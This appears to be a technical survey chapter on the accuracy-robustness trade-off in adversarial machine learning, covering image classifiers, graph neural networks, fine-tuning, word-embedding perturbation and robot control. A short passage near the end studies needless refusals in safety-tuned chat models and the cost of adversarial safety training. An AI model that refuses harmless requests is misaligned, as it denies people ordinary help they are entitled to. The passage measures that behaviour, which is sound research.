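Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, who are not the group behind MixedNUTS, try to break a symmetry instead of building one in. They spread the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image over a larger grid and fill the gaps with a constant value. In the main experiment, each original pixel gets a 5 × 5 block, so 24 of every 25 pixels are inserted ones. A normally trained ResNet-18 gives these results, where the attacks may change the inserted pixels as well as the original ones:

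| Input | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 90.47% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Expanded image | 95.63% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Expanded image, inserted pixels reset after the attack | 95.63% | 88.11% | 86.25% |

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, for example because swapping two hidden units changes nothing. Inserting constant pixels into the image is supposed to break this symmetry and the uniformity of the image grid, which helps training find a better solution. But the inserted pixels never vary during training, so nothing keeps the loss from rising steeply when they change. On this account, an attack follows these steep directions, and resetting the inserted pixels cancels its effect. The proposed reason for the gain in clean accuracy is that the loss is lower at the data, though it also rises more steeply around it.

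Robustness falls only from 0.07% to zero, so the experiment hardly measures a trade-off. The recovery to 88% also depends on the attacker not knowing about the reset, and Bai and colleagues say they don't offer it as an unbeatable defence. In practice, an attacker would have access only to the original image and change only its pixels. The reset would leave those changes in place, but the paper reports no such attack.

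The recovery also does not show that the network tolerates changes to the original pixels. PGD changes the original and inserted pixels by steps of the same size, but it computes the direction for the original pixels while the inserted ones are also changing, so that direction may no longer be harmful after the reset. Another gradient attack, BIM, took 10 steps instead of 20, yet accuracy after the reset was only 60.02%.

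Results from other settings in the paper are more direct evidence against the mechanism. The network's first layer moves across the image two pixels at a time. When each original pixel gets a 2 × 2 block, clean accuracy is 95.13%, almost as high as in the main experiment. But accuracy under PGD after the reset is 0.01%, so changes to the original pixels are enough to fool the network. The gain in clean accuracy therefore doesn't require a weakness confined to the inserted pixels.

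The first layer suggests a simpler explanation. If the baseline has the same first layer, it skips every other position in the original image and immediately discards detail. With 2 × 2 blocks, the layer visits every original pixel and treats all positions alike, so the insertion restores the layer's symmetry under one-pixel shifts instead of breaking it. Other groups' ResNet-18 networks reach about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without inserted pixels. The paper doesn't test plainly enlarged images or a first layer that doesn't skip positions, either of which would separate the two explanations.

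### When the output should change with the input

A classifier should give a rotated photograph of a cat the same label, but in other tasks, such as predicting the force on each atom in a molecule, the correct output rotates with the input. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) concerns robustness guarantees for such tasks on graphs, point clouds and molecules.

The usual definition of robustness, which requires the output to stay nearly the same, fails here. Suppose an atom at (1, 0) feels a force of (−1, 0) towards the origin. Rotating the system by 90 degrees moves the atom to (0, 1), where the correct force is (0, −1). A correct model's output therefore changes by a distance of √2. A model that still predicts (−1, 0) is stable but wrong, which makes it over-robust to a transformation rather than to a small perturbation.

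A suitable definition has to undo the transformation before comparing outputs. Let x′ be a slightly perturbed version of x, and let T be any rotation. The model f is then robust at x if

T⁻¹ f(Tx′)

stays within a chosen distance of f(x) for every rotation T and every x′ within ε of x. In the example, turning the correct prediction (0, −1) back gives (−1, 0), so the change is zero. The over-robust model's prediction turns into (0, 1), which is √2 away from the original output.

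If f is exactly equivariant, T⁻¹ f(Tx′) equals f(x′), and the condition reduces to ordinary robustness inside the ε-ball. The architecture handles the rotations, but another method must protect against small perturbations. Randomized smoothing can do this for a rotation-invariant classifier of point clouds or molecules without breaking the symmetry, since rotating Gaussian noise doesn't change its distribution.

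## Graph neural networks

Graph neural networks are built so that renumbering the nodes doesn't affect their predictions, but an attacker can often change a prediction by adding or removing a few edges. Judging whether the prediction should change is harder than with a photograph, because nobody can look at a large graph and see which class a node belongs to.

### Classifying nodes and attacking edges

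In node classification, a network assigns a class to each node. In Cora, a standard dataset, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers, the edges are citations and the classes are seven research topics. Most graph networks classify nodes by message passing:

1. Each node starts with a list of features, such as the words that a paper contains.
2. The network multiplies every node's features by the same matrix of weights. The result is the node's message.
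3. Each node averages its own message with those of its neighbours and applies a simple nonlinear function.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 with new weights, and the last round gives a score for each class.

After two rounds, a node's scores depend on all nodes up to two edges away.

An attacker who targets one node may add or remove up to Δ edges at that node. Suppose each message is a single number whose sign indicates the class. If a node's message is 0.6 and its two neighbours' messages are 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.7. Adding three neighbours with messages of −0.9 lowers the average to −0.1, which changes the prediction. If the node had started with twenty neighbours and the same average, the three new edges would have lowered the average only to 0.5.

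Changing three edges is a small change for a node with twenty neighbours but a drastic one for a node with two. Papers in the Cora citation graph have 3.9 neighbours on average, and most have fewer than six. Many studies limit only the total number of changes in the graph, which is even less restrictive. Five percent of Cora's 5,278 edges is 263 changes, enough to give 65 papers four new neighbours each.

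*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) also shows that an attack can be harmful even if it preserves every node's number of neighbours. An attacker can replace the edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b without changing how many neighbours any node has. If a and b belong to one class and c and d to the other, this swap replaces two edges within classes with two between them. Repeating it can turn a graph in which neighbours usually share a class into one in which they usually don't.

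### A graph model with a known correct answer

Gosch and colleagues use the contextual stochastic block model, which generates random graphs, to find out when a perturbation changes the correct label. The model assigns each node to one of two classes with equal probability. It then draws the node's features from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the class, as in the Gaussian mixtures of earlier sections, and joins each pair of nodes with probability p if they share a class and q if they don't.

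Anyone who knows these probabilities and the labels of the other nodes can compute the most probable class of a new node. The features and edges are independent given the classes, so each adds separately to the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities. If an edge is four times as likely between nodes of the same class as between nodes of different classes, each neighbour adds ln 4, or about 1.386, in favour of its own class. Missing edges also provide a little evidence, which the following example ignores.

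Take a node with two neighbours of its own class and features that contribute 0.5 in favour of that class. Its log-odds are 0.5 + 2 × 1.386 = 3.27. An attacker then connects it to nodes of the other class:

| Added edges | Log-odds | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.27 | 96% |
| 1 | 1.89 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | −0.89 | 29% |

After the third edge, the other class is more probable. A model that still gives its original answer is over-robust, while one that switched after the first or second edge was vulnerable to a true adversarial example. Removing a same-class edge changes the log-odds by as much as adding an edge to the other class. Gosch and colleagues prove that any combination of these two moves is the quickest way to change the most probable label.

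Their graphs have 1,000 nodes, with p = 0.63% and q = 0.15% to match the average numbers of same-class and different-class neighbours in Cora. The ratio p/q is 4.2, so the example is close to their setting. They vary K, the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. At K = 1, the features contribute 0.5 on average, as in the example. The best classifier then labels 68.4% of nodes correctly from the features alone, 89.8% from the edges alone and 91.7% from both. At K = 5, it labels 99.3% correctly from the features alone.

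### How often the most probable label changes

For each test node, Gosch and colleagues added Δ edges to nodes of the other class and computed the most probable label again. The table gives the share of nodes whose label changed:

| Edges added | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
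| 3 | 58.5% | 46.8% | 28.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as the node has neighbours | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than that | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The budget in the last row is common in attacks on single nodes. Unless the features are very informative, it lets an attacker change the most probable label of most nodes. Gosch and colleagues conclude that common perturbation sets include a large fraction of graphs with changed labels. But the table counts nodes, with one deliberately harmful graph for each, so it does not measure that fraction. The same perturbation sets also contain many graphs in which the new edges connect the node to others of its own class and make its label more certain.

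### Over-robustness in seven architectures

Gosch and colleagues use the Bayes-optimal classifier as a reference for the correct label. For each node, they count how many edge changes a model withstands and how many of those come before the reference changes its answer. They divide both counts by the node's number of neighbours and average over nodes. Over-robustness is the difference between the two averages, divided by the first. For example, if a model kept its answer through four added edges at a node where the reference kept its answer through only two, half of the model's robustness there would be over-robustness.

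They tested six graph networks and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary network that looks only at a node's own features. The attacker could change as many edges as the node had neighbours. One attack, which they call weak, connects the node to the other-class nodes whose features most resemble its own. The other, Nettack, chooses edges that fool a simplified graph network. The results at K = 1, without and with label propagation, are:

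| Network | Clean accuracy | Over-robustness, weak attack | Over-robustness, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 64.6%, then 89.3% | 30.7%, then 15.2% | 28.4%, then 10.2% |
| GCN | 81.2%, then 87.6% | 25.7%, then 19.3% | 6.0%, then 2.0% |
| SGC | 82.9%, then 88.0% | 23.9%, then 17.3% | 2.9%, then 1.1% |
| APPNP | 82.4%, then 88.4% | 24.3%, then 18.2% | 9.0%, then 3.1% |
| GAT | 80.8%, then 88.2% | 26.6%, then 17.3% | 12.7%, then 4.4% |
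| GATv2 | 81.5%, then 88.0% | 26.6%, then 18.2% | 13.3%, then 6.3% |
| GraphSAGE | 79.9%, then 88.1% | 26.8%, then 18.6% | 15.7%, then 7.1% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 11.3% | 5.6% |

The graph convolutional network (GCN) averages neighbours' messages with fixed weights, and SGC is a version without the nonlinear step. APPNP spreads predictions over longer distances. GAT and GATv2 learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE treats a node's own features separately from its neighbours'.

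Edge changes can't affect the MLP, so it withstands every attack and shows how over-robust a perfectly robust model would be. Under the weak attack, the graph networks are almost as over-robust. They have to infer the neighbours' labels from features, and this attack chooses neighbours whose features suggest the wrong class. The new edges may even strengthen the original prediction.

Nettack finds edges that fool most of the networks before the label changes, so it measures less over-robustness. GR-BCD, which follows the gradients of the attacked network, measures only 3.9% over-robustness for the GCN. The same network can therefore be over-robust to some edges and vulnerable to others. A weak attack can also reverse the ranking of methods by robustness. When the attacker adds random edges to the other class, label propagation appears least robust by the usual measure, but it is the most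 robust for K up to 0.5 when only changes that preserve the label are counted.

### Label propagation

Label propagation ignores node features. It starts from the known labels and repeatedly replaces each node's class scores with a mixture of its neighbours' scores and its own starting values. Gosch and colleagues combine it with a neural network by using the network's predicted probabilities as starting values for the unlabelled nodes.

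In the block model at K = 1, supplying the neighbours' labels raises the clean accuracy of the six graph networks by 5 to 8 points and lowers their over-robustness under both attacks. The networks were trained normally, so their over-robustness is a sign of missing information, not a side effect of a defence. The added labels bring the predictions closer to the Bayes-optimal ones, both on clean graphs and on graphs where the perturbation has changed the correct label.

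Gosch and colleagues say that label propagation doesn't reduce test accuracy, but their results show small losses where the features are very informative. At K = 5, label propagation lowers the GCN's accuracy from 96.0% to 94.7%.

On real citation graphs no one can compute the Bayes-optimal answer, so the evidence for over-robustness is indirect. On Cora-ML, a larger version of the Cora graph, Gosch and colleagues added edges between papers and others from a single different class. For papers with one neighbour, a GCN's prediction typically stayed the same after more than ten such edges were added. The researchers conjecture that the most robust of these predictions are over-robust. Adding label propagation made the predictions change after fewer new edges, while clean accuracy went from 87.1% to 86.7%, well within the variation between data splits.

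### A theorem that removes the trade-off

Gosch and colleagues also prove that classifying one newly added node involves no trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The theorem concerns a classifier that minimises

clean error + λ₁ · adversarial error + λ₂ · over-robust error

where λ₁ and λ₂ can be any weights that aren't negative. Both robustness terms count only nodes on which the classifier agrees with the reference before the attack. Adversarial error is the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not the reference's. Over-robust error is the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the reference's answer but not the classifier's. If the reference is Bayes-optimal and the classifier can be any function from a set that includes the Bayes-optimal one, every minimiser of the sum is Bayes-optimal.

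The proof takes three steps. The Bayes-optimal classifier has the lowest possible clean error by definition. It always agrees with a Bayes-optimal reference, so its two robustness errors are zero. Any classifier that differs from it on a share of graphs with positive probability has a higher clean error and can't make up for this elsewhere, since the other terms can't fall below zero. (Ties between the classes must have probability zero.)

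This argument doesn't depend on edges. Gosch and colleagues adapted it from a 2019 proof by Suggala and colleagues for independent examples such as images, and it would also apply to the weak-feature distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. The Bayes-optimal classifier for that distribution has almost no robust accuracy by the usual definition, but it makes no robust errors when its own predictions serve as the reference. The two theorems define error differently, so one doesn't refute the other.

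The trade-off between robustness and accuracy also returns in the block model under the usual definition, which still counts the original label as correct after an attack. At K = 1, an attacker with a budget of two edges more than the node has neighbours can change the Bayes-optimal answer for 99.4% of nodes. By the usual definition, the Bayes-optimal classifier has 91.7% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while a classifier that uses only the features has 68.4% of both. The features correspond to Tsipras and colleagues' strong feature, and the edges to their weak ones.

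The right definition depends on what an attack does to the node. Gosch and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account has changed class, so a model that still classifies it as genuine is wrong. But if the owner of a fake account befriends genuine users to look like one of them, the account is still fake. The new edges are misleading evidence, and a model that still classifies the account as fake is right. In the block model, too, a node's class is set before its edges, so an attacker's edges don't change the class, only what someone unaware of the attack should believe it is.

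Robustness alone doesn't ensure accuracy. Gosch and colleagues show that a classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes-optimal answer has no adversarial or over-robust error, because both errors are defined only where the classifier is correct on the clean graph. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the Bayes-optimal classifier. An ordinary graph network may be unable to represent that classifier, because the network doesn't take the known labels as input.

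### Adversarial training and memorised test nodes

Adversarial training on graphs works as it does on images, except that the program searches for harmful edge changes. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found a basic fault in how earlier studies had tested this method. All eight studies they list used a transductive setting, in which the training graph already contains the test nodes, but not their labels. After training, the attacker changes the edges of this same graph.

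A model can defeat any such attack by storing the clean graph and using it in place of the attacked one. Its robust accuracy then equals its clean accuracy, but neither measures accuracy on new nodes. Real networks can come close to this through self-training, which earlier studies often used with the test nodes among the unlabelled examples. The final network therefore learned the first network's clean-graph predictions for the test nodes. In the robust self-training experiments on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the additional images were not the test images.

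Gosch and colleagues found that most of the robustness an influential 2019 method seemed to gain from adversarial training came from self-training. Without self-training, adversarial training could make a graph convolutional network (GCN) less robust. GPRGNN, a more flexible network, kept almost constant accuracy under very strong attacks by memorising which features went with which predicted label.

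They therefore repeated the experiments in an inductive setting, with the test nodes absent during training. They also limited the number of changes at each node to half its number of neighbours. For the node with two neighbours in the example above, this allows one change, which leaves the log-odds at 1.89 and the label unchanged. When they limited only the total number of changes across the graph, GPRGNN learned to nearly ignore the edges on a small example graph. This makes it robust in the same way as the MLP, but it loses the information in the edges.

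GPRGNN learns how much weight to give to nodes one step away, two steps away and so on up to ten, whereas a GCN's averaging is fixed. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy when the attacker may change a quarter as many edges as the test nodes have, within the limit for each node:

| Dataset | GCN, normal training | GPRGNN, normal training | GPRGNN, adversarial training | Clean-accuracy gap for GPRGNN |
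|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0% / 45.3% | 74.2% / 50.8% | 73.7% / 70.1% | −0.5 |
| Cora | 79.9% / 47.9% | 81.8% / 61.7% | 82.4% / 70.0% | +0.6 |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% / 48.5% | 83.5% / 57.0% | 83.3% / 74.4% | −0.2 |
| Pubmed | 77.4% / 52.8% | 78.8% / 54.0% | 80.5% / 74.7% | +1.7 |
| WikiCS | 74.6% / 35.4% | 72.8% / 49.7% | 73.3% / 62.8% | +0.5 |
| Squirrel | 42.0% / 15.8% | 40.0% / 28.4% | 37.8% / 33.8% | −2.2 |
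| Block model, mostly different-class edges | 62.0% / 45.1% | 86.5% / 59.6% | 85.5% / 67.0% | −1.0 |

Gosch and colleagues stress that their adversarially trained network is 1.7 points more accurate than a GCN on clean Citeseer data. However, it is 0.5 points less accurate than a normally trained GPRGNN, which is the fairer comparison. Relative to that baseline, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by an average of 0.2 points across the seven datasets, while the standard errors of the individual accuracies range from about half a point to four points. The experiment therefore shows no clear loss of clean accuracy, while robust accuracy rises by 5 to 21 points. When perturbations are limited only across the whole graph, the average drop in clean accuracy is 0.7 points, which is also within the noise.

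Gosch and colleagues combined adversarial training with self-training, which can raise clean accuracy by itself, as it did on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. If the normally trained networks in the comparison weren't also self-trained, self-training could have hidden a small drop in clean accuracy caused by adversarial training.

Gosch and colleagues also report guarantees from a form of randomized smoothing that deletes and adds edges at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. On Citeseer, the GCN classifies 1.7% of nodes correctly with a guarantee against three added edges, compared with 44.1% for a normally trained GPRGNN and 69.1% for an adversarially trained one. Nodes in Citeseer have only 3.5 neighbours on average, so some of these guarantees may cover graphs in which the added edges have made another class more probable.

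### Defences and verification since 2024

Many defences remove or discount suspicious-looking edges. *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (2025) warns that this may destroy structure the network needs, which can lower clean accuracy. In the block model, deleting a genuine same-class edge removes as much evidence as a successful attack on that edge would. The paper instead proposes scoring each edge by how well it withstands perturbations and keeping only the robust ones.

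High robustness in recent results is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the perturbations change the correct label. *GJDNet* (2026) reports that its defence stays stable on Cora as Nettack changes more edges at a node, whereas several older networks lose accuracy sharply after two changes. In the block model fitted to Cora's average degrees, three edges to the other class change the most probable label for 47% of nodes at K = 1. If Cora behaves similarly, some of the older networks' changed predictions could be reasonable, and some of the new defence's stability could be over-robustness.

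Programs that certify the robustness of graph networks have the same ambiguity. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) defines a network as robust at a node if its prediction stays the same on every allowed graph, even if the correct label changes. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) tests limits of one, two and five changes per node. One change rarely alters the most probable label in the block model, but five is more than the number of neighbours most papers in Cora have.

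*AHSG* (2024) is an exception. It presents an attack meant to preserve a node's meaning and checks this with Gosch and colleagues' reference test. Even this test relies on a node's most probable label, which is wrong for about one node in thirteen, since the reference classifier is 92.4% accurate on clean block-model graphs.

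## Settings where robust training keeps or raises accuracy

Adversarial training on graphs caused no clear loss of clean accuracy when the changes at each node were tightly limited. In some other settings, training on perturbed inputs raises clean accuracy. This happens with very small training sets, and it may happen when robust self-training uses extra images and small perturbation radii. The other cases involve large ImageNet networks, networks reused for a new task, and networks that process text. In most of these, nobody has shown that the more accurate network also withstands attacks.

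### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed images

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used perturbed images as extra training data for networks meant to classify clean ones. They worked mainly with EfficientNets, convolutional networks in sizes from B0 to B7. As usual, training a B3 only on ImageNet images perturbed by up to 4/255 gave lower clean accuracy, 78.2% instead of 81.7%.

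Researchers suspected that batch normalisation was partly responsible for the loss of clean accuracy when networks train on both clean and perturbed images. This step, used in many networks, subtracts a feature's average over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 3 on perturbed ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so a typical clean value becomes −0.71 and a typical perturbed value becomes 0.71. Later layers then have to handle two different ranges of values. If the network normalises each group separately, both typical values become 0.

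Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a main set of normalisation layers and an auxiliary set. All other layers serve both kinds of image. A training step works as follows:

1. The program perturbs a batch of images with PGD, using the auxiliary set to compute the gradients.
2. It computes the loss on the clean images with the main set and the loss on the perturbed images with the auxiliary set.
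3. It adds the two losses and adjusts the weights to lower the sum.

After training, the program discards the auxiliary set. The resulting ImageNet accuracies are:

| Network | Normal training | AdvProp at 1/255 | AdvProp at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

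Larger networks gain more accuracy from robust training and tolerate larger perturbations. The accuracy of the large EfficientNet-B8 rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, which was then the best ImageNet result without additional data.

Separate normalisation statistics help some networks much more than others. When Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on clean and perturbed images with shared statistics, its accuracy was 3.2 points lower than with normal training. With AdvProp, which keeps separate statistics for the two kinds of image, it was 0.4 points higher. On EfficientNet-B7, accuracy rose by 0.6 points with shared statistics and 0.7 with AdvProp. Increasing the perturbation radius to 6/255 widened the difference slightly, to 0.3 points (85.0% with shared statistics and 85.3% with AdvProp).

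The gains also require more computation. With five PGD steps, each AdvProp update takes about seven passes through the network, compared with one for normal training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) cut AdvProp's training to 15 epochs to limit the computation, and accuracy fell to 66.8%.

### What AdvProp does for robustness

Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack. The final network uses the main normalisation layers, which processed only clean images during training, so there is little reason to expect it to withstand PGD.

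Training with AdvProp improves B7's results on difficult images that no attacker has optimised. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but unusually hard photographs, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. On Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in pictures but keeps the shapes, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.6%. On ImageNet-C, whose images have noise, blur and similar faults, a weighted error score fell from 59.4 to 52.9. These improvements are much larger than the 0.7-point gain on ordinary ImageNet images.

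Results with the discarded layers suggest that the trade-off remains. Xie and colleagues classified clean images with each set of layers. B7 had 85.2% accuracy with the main set but 83.3% with the auxiliary set, 1.2 points below the normally trained network. B0 had 73.7% accuracy with the auxiliary set, 3.6 points below normal training. Some of this drop occurs because the auxiliary statistics don't fit clean images. Still, to get the benefit of both sets, a user would have to know which images an attacker had changed, as with Hou and Liu's threat-conditional network.

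### Robust ImageNet networks on other tasks

In transfer learning, a developer trains a network on a large dataset and then adapts it to a smaller one. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that robust networks often transfer better than standard ones, even though they are less accurate on ImageNet and higher ImageNet accuracy usually goes with better transfer. The team adversarially trained four ResNet architectures on ImageNet at ℓ2 radii from 0.01 to 5 and adapted them to twelve other image datasets. An ImageNet picture enters these networks as about 150,000 colour values, so a radius of 3 allows every value to shift by about two of its 255 steps.

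In the simpler of their two methods, they froze the network and trained only a new last layer on clean images from the new dataset. The results for a ResNet-50 include these, with accuracy on ImageNet itself in the first row:

| Dataset | Normal | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.80% | 74.78% | 70.43% | 62.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.61% | 85.35% | 92.86% | 94.77% |
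| CIFAR-100 | 57.94% | 65.61% | 77.14% | 79.43% |
| Aircraft (100 models) | 37.27% | 38.79% | 41.83% | 39.32% |
| Caltech-256 (everyday objects) | 82.21% | 82.10% | 79.72% | 75.42% |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 90.92% | 91.05% | 87.84% | 82.54% |
| Birdsnap (500 bird species) | 48.35% | 49.19% | 45.38% | 37.10% |

At a perturbation radius of 3, the network loses 13 points of accuracy on ImageNet but gains 15 on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100. It loses 8 points on pets and 11 on birds.

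Image resolution explains much of this pattern. CIFAR pictures are tiny and have to be enlarged about sevenfold in each direction, so they contain no fine detail. Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all twelve datasets to CIFAR's size and enlarged them again. On Caltech-256, the normal ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.21% to 42.73%, while the robust one's fell from 75.42% to 59.79%. On pets, the robust network went from 8 points behind to 15 points ahead. A network that has learned to ignore small changes apparently depends less on fine detail, so it copes better when that detail is missing, though it is worse at telling bird species apart.

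The benefit shrinks when the developer retrains the whole network. At a radius of 3, the robust network then reaches 98.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 87.26% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.20% and 85.02% for the normal ResNet-50. Salman and colleagues also compared the best robust network for each dataset with the best normal one. Outside the two CIFAR datasets, the robust networks led by at most 1.4 points, and they were slightly but not significantly behind on flowers and pets.

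Some of the gains on other datasets probably have nothing to do with robustness. When the training radius rose from 0 to 0.01, the accuracy of the widest network, WRN-50-4, improved from 57.68% to 72.88% on CIFAR-100 with the network frozen. A perturbation of that size, spread over the whole image, changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of a step. The next widest network fell by less than a point, from 60.14% to 59.52%. The jump in WRN-50-4 is more likely to come from some other difference between its two training runs. The reported advantages of 2 to 4 points on Birdsnap, Food-101 and SUN397 with frozen networks seem to come from this same network at this same radius. The CIFAR gains are better supported, because they grow steadily with the radius in every architecture.

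All these figures are clean accuracies. Salman and colleagues did not test whether the adapted networks were still robust.

### Accuracy and robustness during fine-tuning

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured clean and robust accuracy while fine-tuning a network on new tasks. They started from a vision transformer pretrained non-adversarially on 14 million images, so the study does not directly test Salman and colleagues' finding. They attacked the network using PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of only 1/255, on five datasets.

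On Caltech-256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose with it at first, peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Robust accuracy also rose and then fell on the other datasets. Li and colleagues infer that the network first adapts features it already has and later picks up fragile ones from the new data. The decline was gentlest on CIFAR-10, whose classes all occur in the original training data, and steeper on bird species and dog breeds.

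They compared seven ways of fine-tuning, or adjusting, the network. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, and linear probing trains only the last layer. BitFit changes only the constants that each layer adds to its output, while Compacter and three other methods insert small trainable components. Li and colleagues scored each method by the area under its curve of best available combinations of clean and robust accuracy:

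| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

They recommend BitFit for simple tasks and Compacter for complex ones. But Compacter leads by only 0.01 on each of the three harder datasets, so BitFit is the best or nearly the best everywhere. The choice of method evidently affects the balance between accuracy and robustness, and changing every weight is not the best option on any dataset.

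The paper also uses the weak-feature distribution of Tsipras and colleagues to argue that full fine-tuning lets a classifier reach 99% accuracy with weaker features. This argument rests on an error in the variance. In the paper's model, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which changes no prediction and so cannot reduce the feature strength needed for 99% accuracy. The paper's measurements don't depend on this argument.

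### Perturbed word embeddings

Language models convert each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Unlike words, embeddings can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so adversarial training can perturb them much as it perturbs pixels. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) did this while fine-tuning BERT-base and the larger RoBERTa-large on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

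FreeLB runs PGD in a small ball around the embeddings of a sentence. At each step it also computes how the weights should change to lower the loss, and at the end it updates the weights once with the average of these changes. FreeLB therefore trains on several perturbed versions of each sentence with the same amount of computation as ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the final version.

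The overall GLUE score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. The RoBERTa experiments are fairly careful, with five runs per setting and a comparison with PGD. Median accuracy rose from 85.61% to 88.13% on RTE, a small task of judging whether one text implies another. On CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a correlation score rose from 67.57 to 71.12.

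A shortage of training examples could explain those two gains, but not these results for BERT-base. Its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.7% on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, and fell from 84.8% to 83.5% on MRPC, which has only 3,700.

Zhu and colleagues found that the loss rose less around each input after training with FreeLB, and they attribute the better accuracy to this smoothness. Replacing one word with another usually changes the embedding by much more than FreeLB's small perturbations can, so their claim that their attacker is strictly stronger than one who edits text is doubtful. This difference in size may also be why accuracy doesn't suffer. In a photograph, by contrast, useful information can be as faint as the perturbation.

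### Language models and needless refusals

For today's chat models, robustness usually means refusing harmful requests even when someone has worded them to avoid a refusal. Clean accuracy corresponds to how well the model does ordinary work, including whether it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous.

*AdvChain* (2025) measures this cost for two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Its adversarial tuning includes examples of needless hesitation followed by a correction. Each cell gives the score before and after tuning on two mathematics tests and one programming test:

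| Model | Math-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 92.80%, then 93.40% | 51.30%, then 49.33% | 37.60%, then 36.50% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.00%, then 96.20% | 71.35%, then 69.50% | 53.03%, then 52.40% |

Five of the six scores fall, by between 0.6 and 2 points. The largest drops are on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so each of those drops amounts to less than one problem. The tuned models refused harmless prompts much less often than models with conventional safety training, but that comparison doesn't show how many needless refusals their own safety training added to the original model.

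*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares the trained models' refusals with those of the original models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Self-RedTeam, an existing adversarial method, significantly lowered several scores for general knowledge and instruction following. It also made the models less willing to answer harmless prompts, slightly for Qwen and more for Llama. The paper's own method, AdvGame-DPO-MD, kept general performance close to the original. As with image models, the loss in performance depends heavily on the training method.

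A comparison across models can't show whether robustness causes needless refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and compliance with harmful requests in 21 models, whose rates of needless refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.46 and 0.41. The models also differ in size, data and training, and these differences can hide a trade-off, as they do on the RobustBench leaderboard.

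### Robot control

A robot that makes more mistakes in normal use can be dangerous even if nobody attacks it. A 2021 study concluded that adversarial training made robots worse overall. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models on three tasks to see whether newer methods had changed this. They tried larger networks, vision transformers, smoother activation functions, different training settings and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

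The first task was steering a simulated car from camera images. In summer and winter conditions, which matched the training data, most normally trained networks completed all 200 runs without leaving the road. Adversarial training harmed the driving of larger networks and transformers less than that of the basic network, but none drove safely after training at the larger perturbation radii. Adversarial training made every type of network drive worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data. These runs involved no attacker, so the crash counts measure how much robust training harms normal driving but not how much it protects against attacks.

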